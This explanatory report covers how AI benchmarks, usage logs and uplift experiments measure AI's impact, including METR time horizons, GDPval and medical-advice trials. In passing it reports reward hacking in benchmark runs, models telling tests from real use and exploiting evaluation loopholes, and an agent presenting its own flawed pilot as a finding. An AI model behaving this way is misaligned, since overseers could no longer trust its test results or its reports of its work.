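# AI capability benchmarks and real-world use: how each is measured and what each says about AI's impact

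## The steps between a test score and an effect in the world

Researchers judge the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) from two kinds of evidence. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which measures what an AI system can do under test. The other is evidence of use: stored records of what people asked a system, surveys of workers and firms, field experiments, government statistics. The two can lie far apart. Raters judged that language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, could speed up 94% of the tasks in US computer and mathematical jobs, while the usage logs of Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic, covered 33%, according to Massenkoff and McCrory's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). (Both are weighted scores, in which some tasks count half.)

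The 94% figure is a judgement about what is possible, and the 33% figure is a record of what people do with one company's model. Neither measures an effect, such as whether programmers got more done or earned less. That has to be measured at a later step.

### The chain

For an AI capability to affect the world, a model must be able to do a task, a product must offer that capability, and people must adopt the product and use it for that task. Their performance must change as a result, and that change must then affect an outcome such as output, wages, health or harm. Each step has its own name and its own ways of being measured.

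| Step | Term | Usual instruments |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do the task | Capability | Benchmarks, raters' judgements |
| A product or workplace offers it | Deployment | Product rules, interviews with firms |
| People or firms take it up | Adoption | Surveys, official statistics |
| They use it for particular tasks | Automation or augmentation | Usage logs, task-level surveys |
| Their performance changes | Uplift | Experiments |
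| The change reaches an outcome | Output, wages, health, harm | Official statistics, company and medical records |

Capability means what an AI system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Before a test, engineers try to get the model's best performance by choosing the prompt, the tools it may call, the computing budget and sometimes extra training, a process called elicitation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, notes that scores often depend heavily on these choices and that real products often run with different ones. A model may therefore do less in a product than its score suggests if the company gives it a small computing budget, or more if the company builds good tools around it.

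Deployment is the step of making a system available in a particular product, workplace or service, with its rules and safeguards. A system that scores well may still go unused at this step. Raters gave the highest feasibility rating to authorizing drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies, yet Anthropic's researchers had not observed Claude doing this task. They say such gaps may come from legal constraints, the need for special software or human checks, or limits of the model itself. The delay varies by field. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that coding assistants took one to four years from release to spread widely among software developers. Diagnostic systems that match human experts in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training.

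The lag also appears inside single firms. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) drew on 16 interviews at 12 companies and found that at four of them, experiments with AI were more advanced than anything in production. No company reported production work at the top two levels of the study's six-level scale. The researchers recruited through professional networks and so mostly reached people who already knew AI well, so the sample is a poor guide to firms less interested in AI.

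Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a system at all, so an accountant who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as much as a programmer who works in one all day. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives and describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" at most firms, where it consists mostly of subscriptions. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, use the same phrase for workers' adoption. Their national survey found people using AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them, fewer than half of workers used it. In November, Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reported that executives thought most companies had paid for AI tools but had not yet worked out what to do next.

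People use a tool for some tasks and not others. Usage logs, which record what users asked a system and what it did, show which tasks they bring to it. Logs also help to separate automation, in which the model does the task itself, from augmentation, in which it helps a person do it. A support clerk who lets the model answer routine complaints spends time only on whatever checking the answers need. A clerk who writes the answers and asks the model to fix the tone still does the task, but may get through more letters. Massenkoff and McCrory expect automated use to better predict effects on jobs, so their measure gives augmentative use half weight.

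Uplift is the difference a model makes to what a person achieves, compared with the same person without it or with an older tool. A person can't do the same task for the first time twice, so experimenters usually assign people at random to work with or without the model and compare the two groups' averages. The result depends heavily on what the comparison group can use. A chatbot may add a lot for someone with only a textbook but little for someone with a web browser. The same comparison applies to danger. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

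Measured gains tend to be smaller in settings closer to ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues report that productivity gains usually range from 20% to 60% in controlled studies and from 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces, with outliers at both ends. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviewed evidence from software engineering and clinical work and found that users, vendors and developers overestimated the benefits before deployment. The causes it gives include the difficulty of fitting a tool into existing work and the effort of checking its output.

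The effect of a change in performance also depends on conditions outside the model. Employment or wages can rise if demand for a firm's product grows at least as fast as output per worker, but if demand stays flat, the firm may produce the same amount with fewer people. Testing the model cannot show which will happen. Similarly, a chatbot's correct diagnosis improves a patient's health only if the patient describes the right symptoms, believes the answer and acts on it, and if treatment is available.

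Few studies follow a case through every step from a test score to a real-world effect. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that evaluators rarely connect tests of models, which are easy to scale, with local pilots among users. Benchmarks provide little evidence on how people adopt, work around or ignore a tool, and pilots in different offices are hard to compare.

### Multiplying the steps

For work, one rough way to join the steps is to multiply them:

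**gain in output = F × U × S × C**

F, the feasible share, is the part of working time spent on tasks a model could speed up. U is the share of that work in which people use AI. S is the fraction of time they save when they use it, and C is the share of the saved time they turn into more output.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in total. A model could speed up 80% of that work, or 3,200 hours. Staff use it for a quarter of those hours, 800, and save 30% of the time, which frees 240 hours. Half of the freed time, 120 hours, goes into extra output, for a gain of 3% (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03).

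If staff used AI wherever it is feasible and every saved hour became output, the gain would be 0.8 × 1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.24, or 24%. That is eight times the earlier 3% with the same model, because staff use AI four times as much and twice as much of the saved time becomes output. Starting from 3% again, a better model that raises the feasible share from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase the gain to about 3.4%, while using the old model for twice as much of the work would increase it to 6%. In practice the factors move together, since people will probably use a more reliable model more often and spend less time checking its work.

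Each factor has to describe the work that remains after the earlier factors are applied. S, for example, is the time saved on tasks for which people chose to use AI. They probably choose the tasks where it helps most, so an average saving from a task that an experimenter picked may not fit. The product is also calculated as if staff work at their old pace in the hours they free up. If they work at their new, faster pace, the cautious estimate becomes 3.2% and the optimistic one 32%.

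Researchers estimate the factors from different sources. F usually comes from raters and U from surveys or logs. S can come from experiments, but Anthropic has also estimated it from 100,000 Claude.ai conversations by comparing how long each task would take without AI and how long it took with AI. The model's estimates of task length showed promising accuracy on a set of software tasks, but transcripts don't include the time users spend correcting the answer afterwards. C is the hardest to observe, because people can spend a saved hour on another project, a colleague's problem or a longer break.

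Economists use the same kind of multiplication to estimate AI's effect on whole countries. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in productivity is roughly the share of tasks that AI affects times the average cost saving on those tasks. The result depends almost entirely on the inputs. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), an April 2024 version of Acemoglu's paper put the gain over ten years at no more than about 0.71%, or 0.55% after allowing for tasks that are hard to learn. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used the same theorem and estimated a gain of about 20%, by multiplying the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by a productivity effect of 175.1% and by labour's share of costs (57%).

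The larger figure should be lowered for two reasons. It has no factor for adoption, so it assumes that firms use AI in every exposed task. It also treats 175.1%, a rise in output per hour, as a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. Work done 2.75 times as fast takes 36% of the original time, a saving of 64%. Using 64% lowers the product to about 7%, which is still about ten times Acemoglu's 0.71%.

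An estimate that includes adoption falls in between. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD working paper, combines task-level gains with exposure and likely adoption rates. Its main estimates are that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital together), or roughly 2.5% to 6% over a decade. In a related OECD paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, projected gains in several countries are up to 50% smaller than in those with high exposure and wide adoption, such as the United States. Part of that difference comes from assumptions about how fast each country adopts AI.

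Even the feasible share depends on how it is defined. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and finds that 42% of US jobs are exposed. It started from ratings by the same research team whose work produced the 19.9% figure for tasks.

The formula also omits changes in quality, new kinds of work, and effects on other people. Because it counts only hours, it gives no credit for a better report written in the same time, and it treats a worse report written faster as a gain. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Acemoglu said the real promise of AI lies in new tasks that workers could not do before, and gave podcasts as an example of a new product that greatly expanded the demand for news. The other people affected include the colleague who must check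 a stack of machine-written code and the scientist elsewhere who builds on a result that AI helped to find. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects mainly to the omission of these effects on others. It argues that faster research alone could double the growth rate of productivity, and that a paper which sets such channels aside cannot claim to cover AI's whole effect on the economy. This is a fair objection to the paper's scope, but it does not supply a measured value for the missing term, and research has its own steps between a capable model and a usable result.

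### Errors in both directions

An estimate based on capability alone tends to overstate present effects, because it treats the later factors as equal to one. An estimate based on present use tends to understate future effects, because usage logs record what people did with the models, prices and workplace rules of a particular period, and any of these can change within months.

The reason for a gap therefore matters more than its size. Claude's logs could contain no drug refills for several reasons, and they would look the same in each case. If clinics lack the software link to pharmacies, one product release could close the gap quickly. If the law requires a physician's decision, the gap may last for years however good the model becomes. If the model makes dangerous mistakes, the raters were wrong to call the task feasible.

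According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Acemoglu acknowledged in October 2026 that agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) had arrived faster than expected at the time of the earlier productivity estimate, but maintained that adoption in production remained slow. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which can underestimate capabilities that emerge quickly or overreact to technical advances that never reach practical use.

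Ordinary use is an especially weak guide to rare, severe harms. If catastrophic misuse occurred once in ten million conversations (an invented rate), a random sample of one million would contain no cases about 90% of the time.

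## What capability benchmarks measure and what they leave out

Ordinary use shows little of what a model could do, so benchmark designers deliberately set it tasks. They choose the tasks, the tools the model gets, the scoring rule and how to combine hundreds of results into one number. Two careful teams can make these choices differently and report very different numbers for the same model.

A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. A driving theory exam is a good test of whether someone knows the road signs but a poor test of whether they can park. Similarly, a model's score on a coding benchmark shows how well it did on those coding tasks. Estimating how much of a programmer's job the model could take over requires further evidence.

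### How a benchmark is built

Designers choose a benchmark's tasks according to what they want to know. In November 2026 the analyst firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark meant to compare the strongest models in the fields where the firm thinks they will matter most. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading, but leaves out government and real estate (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Fourteen specialised data suppliers helped to make its 206 tasks. The firm criticises benchmarks that pick fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation, because AI's impact is so uneven across the economy. Choosing fields by expected impact is a sensible way to rank the best models, but it means that a GDPx score doesn't measure the share of the economy's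 work a model could do.

Designers also choose how hard a benchmark is. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on GDPx at its release, scored 12%. Kan and colleagues consider the low score a strength of the benchmark, because a test that every strong model passes cannot show which is better. The same model can score 12% on a test made to be hard and 90% on an older one.

The next step is elicitation, in which engineers connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes results back to it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, moved from its own testing software to a widely used package from the UK AI Security Institute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, compares five models on the same tasks under both. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software, which METR took as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive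 to the scaffold. The differences were small compared with those from changing the tasks.

A benchmark's designers have to decide what counts as success. A program can run hidden tests on the model's code or compare its answer with a stored one. When a program can't judge the output, a person or another language model can grade it against a list of requirements. A legal memo that meets nine of ten requirements scores 90% if the grader gives partial credit, and zero if not.

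The last step, aggregation, turns the results into a single figure. GDPx has two rankings because some models have safety filters that block requests about biology or hacking. On the main ranking, which covers every field, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 follows with 16.4%. The second ranking drops the three fields where filters interfere and gives partial credit. Kan and colleagues think either ranking could be considered correct. The main ranking is closer to what a customer can get from the product, while the second is closer to what the model can do.

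### METR's time horizon

The percentage of tasks a model completes is hard to interpret when the set of tasks is arbitrary, so METR proposed a more intuitive measure in March 2025, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For example, the geometric mean of one, two and four hours is two hours. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings.

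The model then attempts each task six times. METR's staff search the runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, and rescore those runs where necessary. Finally they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))**

Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, which is how METR finds the 50% point.

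On the curve, a hypothetical model with H at eight hours and β at 0.6 has an 86% chance of success on a one-hour task, 35% on a 16-hour task and 14% on a 64-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% only on tasks of about 1.6 hours or less. An "eight-hour" model may therefore be dependable only on work that takes a person under two hours, and few employers would accept even a 20% failure rate from a colleague.

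The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time a model can run on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks near a model's horizon, rather than all being close to 50%, so trying again doesn't always help. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

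METR also warns that its human times reflect people new to the work. The tasks are self-contained to make the test fair to both people and AI, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and a familiar code base. A two-hour task in the suite is therefore roughly two hours of work for a new contractor, but an engineer who has maintained the project for years might finish it much faster.

### The trend, and how firm it is

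METR's original data showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which multiplies it by about ten in a year, compared with about 3.3 at the earlier rate. The paper also reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

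The trend depends somewhat on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

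Horizons for particular models are much less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, treated the human completion times as uncertain. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This makes sense because when half the professionals never finish a task, the average time of those who did understates its difficulty. The reanalysis couldn't test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time as well as the horizons.

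Time horizons can also double steadily without ability growing steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes turned out to be about equally hard for models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's models have horizons far above that range, so the finding affects how to interpret growth in earlier years more than it affects estimates of the current pace.

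Measurement becomes difficult for longer tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the model could do nearly all the tasks in the benchmark, which left few failures from which to estimate its limit. By May, METR had added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

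Adding new tasks can raise the highest level of capability a benchmark measures, but it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time, and the timing alone could easily cost more than a million dollars. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the November suite relies mostly on estimated human times, so much of the evidence at the top of the chart rests on somebody's judgement of how long a task would take a person. The week in Faisal's title is also considerably longer than METR's 27 hours.

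### Work that no program can score

In the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

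These results are harder to turn into a trend. Two graders may disagree about whether a research idea is good, and finding out who was right can take a year of research. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Faisal notes that the suite contains few of them. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

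There is reason to expect AI to improve faster at some tasks than at others. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This is easiest where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where answers are easy to check. It cautions that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. Benchmark designers also prefer checkable tasks because they are easier to score, so benchmarks tend to test the kind of work that training improves most.

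### Where a score and the work come apart

The most basic problem with capability benchmarks is their uneven coverage of real-world work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped the tasks in 43 benchmarks for AI agents onto US occupations and found that they tilt strongly towards programming, while most employment and pay are in other work. Averaging more benchmarks does not fix this if nearly all of them test similar work. METR has found similar exponential trends in time horizons in other fields, but at different levels, and expects that horizons would differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An AI system with a 27-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of a few minutes in some other kind of office work.

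Even in programming, automated tests can pass code that people would reject. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on the fix. But the project's maintainers also care about whether they can read the code and maintain it for years. When METR asked maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, they would have rejected about half. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions as the reasons. In a smaller METR study in 2025, which used 18 tasks from two large projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge.

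Those comparisons involved models from 2025 and earlier, and gave the models one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and submit a corrected version. Some of the rejected fixes probably needed only a few more minutes of work to be accepted. Although the test score overstated how much of the work was finished, the maintainers' decisions understated what a developer could get from the model with a second request.

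Contamination also raises scores. If a benchmark's questions and answers appear in the text a model learned from, the model may recall a solution it could not have worked out. OpenAI stopped using one version of SWE-bench in February 2026 partly for this reason, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. The effect varies between models. When researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems in 2024 to match a popular public set, several families of models did markedly worse on the new problems, while the best models of the time lost very little.

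Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret is the obvious way to stop developers from training models on them, and METR will run its private tasks only through providers that agree not to retain the data. But a developer who never sees the tasks can still train a model on thousands of others of the same type. The model does get better at that type of task, but its score rises by more than its ability at the related work the benchmark was meant to represent.

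Flawed tasks can make a benchmark score too high or too low. In tau-bench, an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers under a written company policy. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) showed that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks, because in those cases the right outcome was to leave the booking alone. Anthropic reported the opposite error in a later version of the test. A customer wanted to change a ticket that could not be changed under the airline's rules, and the expected answer was a refusal. The rules did allow an upgrade to a different class, so Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight, which was scored as a failure.

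Such errors are fairly common. OpenAI audited the SWE-bench problems that its models often failed and found that more than half of those it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. When METR prepared its January suite, it dropped 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, almost a third in total, even though experienced people had built the original suite with care. It made most of these changes because the description was confusing, the scorer had a bug or the task was easy to cheat on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also reviews other people's benchmarks. In October 2026 it graded one as verified and three as flawed, and did not have enough information to judge four more (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

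Flawed tasks matter most near the top of the scale. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, a model that scores 94% has solved nearly every task it could, so treating the missing 6% as a remaining weakness underrates the model. The difference between 94% and 95% is mostly noise.

### Tests made from paid work

Some designers have tried to get closer to real jobs by starting from work that somebody was paid to do.

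GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief, a nursing care plan or an engineering drawing. The typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's output with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its own GPT-5.4 won or tied in 83%.

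A month after GDPval, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the Remote Labor Index. Its 240 projects came from freelancers, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The projects include animation, architecture, game design and audio production. The median project took the freelancer about 11 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

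| Test | Source of the tasks | Standard of success | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experienced professionals in 44 occupations | At least as good as an expert's work, in a blind comparison | Just under half at launch (September 2025); 83% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Completed freelance projects | A reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% at launch (October 2025) |
| Epoch's work tasks | Regular work at Epoch AI | Every item that staff would expect of a human colleague | 65% of items on average for the best models (October 2026); no model met the full standard in November |

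Two tests built from paid work gave launch scores of almost 50% and 2.5%, only weeks apart. Their graders set similar standards, so most of the difference must come from the projects. Language models are well suited to writing a report from supplied documents. A freelance animator has to use specialised software and watch the result, and in 2025 agents were bad at both. The launch scores are now more than a year old and don't show how well current models would do, but the gap between them still shows how widely tasks described as "real work" can vary.

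*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports tests of six models on 11 tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff graded the outputs as they would grade a colleague's work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Staff would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision.

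GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a graph too crowded to read. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required taste or inference from examples.

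Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. They included the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. This was a small test at a single research organisation, whose employees set both the tasks and the standard. It is still useful evidence because the graders knew exactly what they would have done with each piece of work.

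The 65% does not mean that 65% of the work is done, because the missing items may be the difficult ones, and somebody has to find the errors before fixing them. A draft that fails the full standard might still save an employee time or waste it, and only experiments with people can settle which. Hong and colleagues also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks keeps a test useful for the next model, but it also holds the average score down even as AI becomes able to do more work.

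Companies have begun to publish figures on requests from their own staff. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do less well on real tasks from employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

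The direction of that gap is more reliable than its size. Naam, an author and investor, did not have METR measurements for these models and inferred them from other benchmark scores. Employees' requests also rely on knowledge of the company, which METR deliberately avoids requiring in its tasks, and people probably bring harder problems to a model once it handles the easy ones. But OpenAI's own account and METR's earlier finding that agents do worse on messier tasks both support the direction of the gap.

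### What even these tests omit

Tests made from paid work start with a brief that somebody has already written. In a job, much of the effort goes into finding out what the client wants, and the client may change course after seeing a draft. GDPval's original version gave the model one attempt and no chance to ask questions. A model's score can therefore be too low if it would have asked a good question, or too high if it would have misunderstood a vaguer request. Such tests also include almost no physical work or work that consists mainly of dealing with people, such as calming a patient or negotiating with a supplier.

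Tests can miss rare, serious mistakes, just as samples of ordinary use can. If an agent deletes a customer's records once in 500 tasks, an evaluator would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. METR says it doesn't publish the horizon at 99% success partly because measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. Yet for payroll or prescriptions, an employer may care more about the last 1% of failures than about the horizon at 50% success.

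The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in real use. The omissions above account for part of this gap, but the models' own behaviour also contributes. The report warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

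## Experiments that measure what a model adds to human work

Researchers test whether a model's imperfect drafts save people time or waste it by having some people do the work with the model and others without it. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's uplift.

### How an uplift experiment works

Employees who use a chatbot may finish their reports sooner because it helps them, because they are faster writers, or because they use it mainly for short reports. Randomly assigning who gets the chatbot for which report makes fast writers and short reports equally likely to be in the group with the chatbot or the group without it. In a large enough experiment, a clear difference between the groups must then come from the chatbot.

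Researchers can randomly assign each participant to work either with AI or without it throughout the experiment. This design suits one-off problems, such as diagnosing a patient, and researchers also use it to test whether chatbots help novices with laboratory biology. It requires many participants because people differ so much in speed and skill that the results of two small groups can differ widely by chance.

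Researchers can also decide at random, for each task, whether a participant uses AI, so that everyone does some tasks with it and some without. A slow worker then slows both sides of the comparison, so a small group can give a usable result. But one task can affect the next. Someone who learns a technique from the model in the morning may use it in the afternoon on a task meant to measure work without AI.

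A newer design gives every participant AI and randomly assigns which model they use. It measures how much better one model is than another, and it has no group that works without AI.

Keeping AI away from a comparison group has become difficult. In METR's 2025 trial with software developers, Becker, Rush and colleagues banned generative AI on the comparison tasks but allowed search engines, some of which use AI behind the scenes (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). As more ordinary tools include AI, the measured difference between the two groups shrinks, even if the model being tested helps just as much as before.

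The result also depends on the rules for the group with AI. Becker and colleagues let developers decide whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so their trial measures the effect of having access. Developers used no AI on about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks that were checked on screen recordings. In other experiments, everyone in the AI group has to use the model at least once. Testing access is closer to what happens when an employer buys a tool, because the result reflects people's good and bad decisions about when to use it. Requiring use shows more clearly how the tool affects a task, but it includes tasks for which few people would have chosen it.

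Researchers then time the work, grade it or do both. Times are comparable only if the finished work is equally good, so someone has to check its quality or set a standard that all of it must meet. Counting output is riskier because AI can raise the count without any more work getting done. Becker and colleagues describe earlier field experiments that found gains of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code or the number of code changes submitted, but a program can be longer without doing more, and a programmer can split one change into three.

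The source of the tasks also matters. When researchers set them, everyone does the same work and graders can agree on the right answers in advance, but participants lack the background knowledge they would have in their own jobs and may not care much about the result. Participants who bring their own work have that knowledge and a real stake in the result, but their tasks all differ, and they control which ones enter the experiment.

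### Tasks set by researchers

Research on medical advice allows an unusually direct comparison between a model's own score and how much it helps the people who use it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems, drawn from ten cases for which doctors had agreed on the answers. Doctors had also prepared the cases. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

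The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. They also gave the cases directly to the models, which identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. Participants who used the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

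Transcripts of the conversations show that many participants left out important details, though they had the case description in front of them. The models named a relevant condition in most conversations, but often among several suggestions, and participants frequently didn't include the right one in their final answer. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told that lying down in a dark room was enough.

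More medical knowledge would have done little to prevent most of these failures, since the models already identified nearly all the conditions when given the full description. The conversations needed follow-up questions about missing details and a clear indication of which suggestions mattered. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with another language model playing the patient predicted the failures. Evaluators often use such simulated patients as a cheap substitute for human participants.

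All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. A model that asks better questions could avoid the first kind of failure, and one that ranks its suggestions clearly could avoid some of the second. The participants were also acting out illnesses they didn't have. A real patient can answer questions that the case description doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse when lying down, but may also be frightened or confused. Newer models still need to be tested with people, because people using a model that scores 95% on its own can still do no better than people using a search engine.

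In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied much easier work. They ran three experiments with 2,691 people in total, on tasks that almost anyone can do alone in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. The chatbot was again GPT-4o.

In the main experiment, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take with and without a chatbot's help. A second sample of 1,001 people, which partly overlapped with the first, did the tasks after being randomly assigned to work alone or with the chatbot.

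| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but expected working with AI to take half as long as it did. AI saved an average of 7.5 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the easier version of each task, it added 10 seconds. If easier and harder versions were about equally common, the average implies that AI saved roughly 25 seconds on the harder ones.

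Participants spent 48.7 seconds on the prompt, more than half of the total time, although 41% of prompts were copies of the task instructions. A faster model would not have reduced that time much. Asking a model for a sum takes about as long as doing it, but asking for a long report takes much less time than writing one. The result therefore applies to short tasks in a chat window and is probably not very informative about an agent that works for an hour on a single request.

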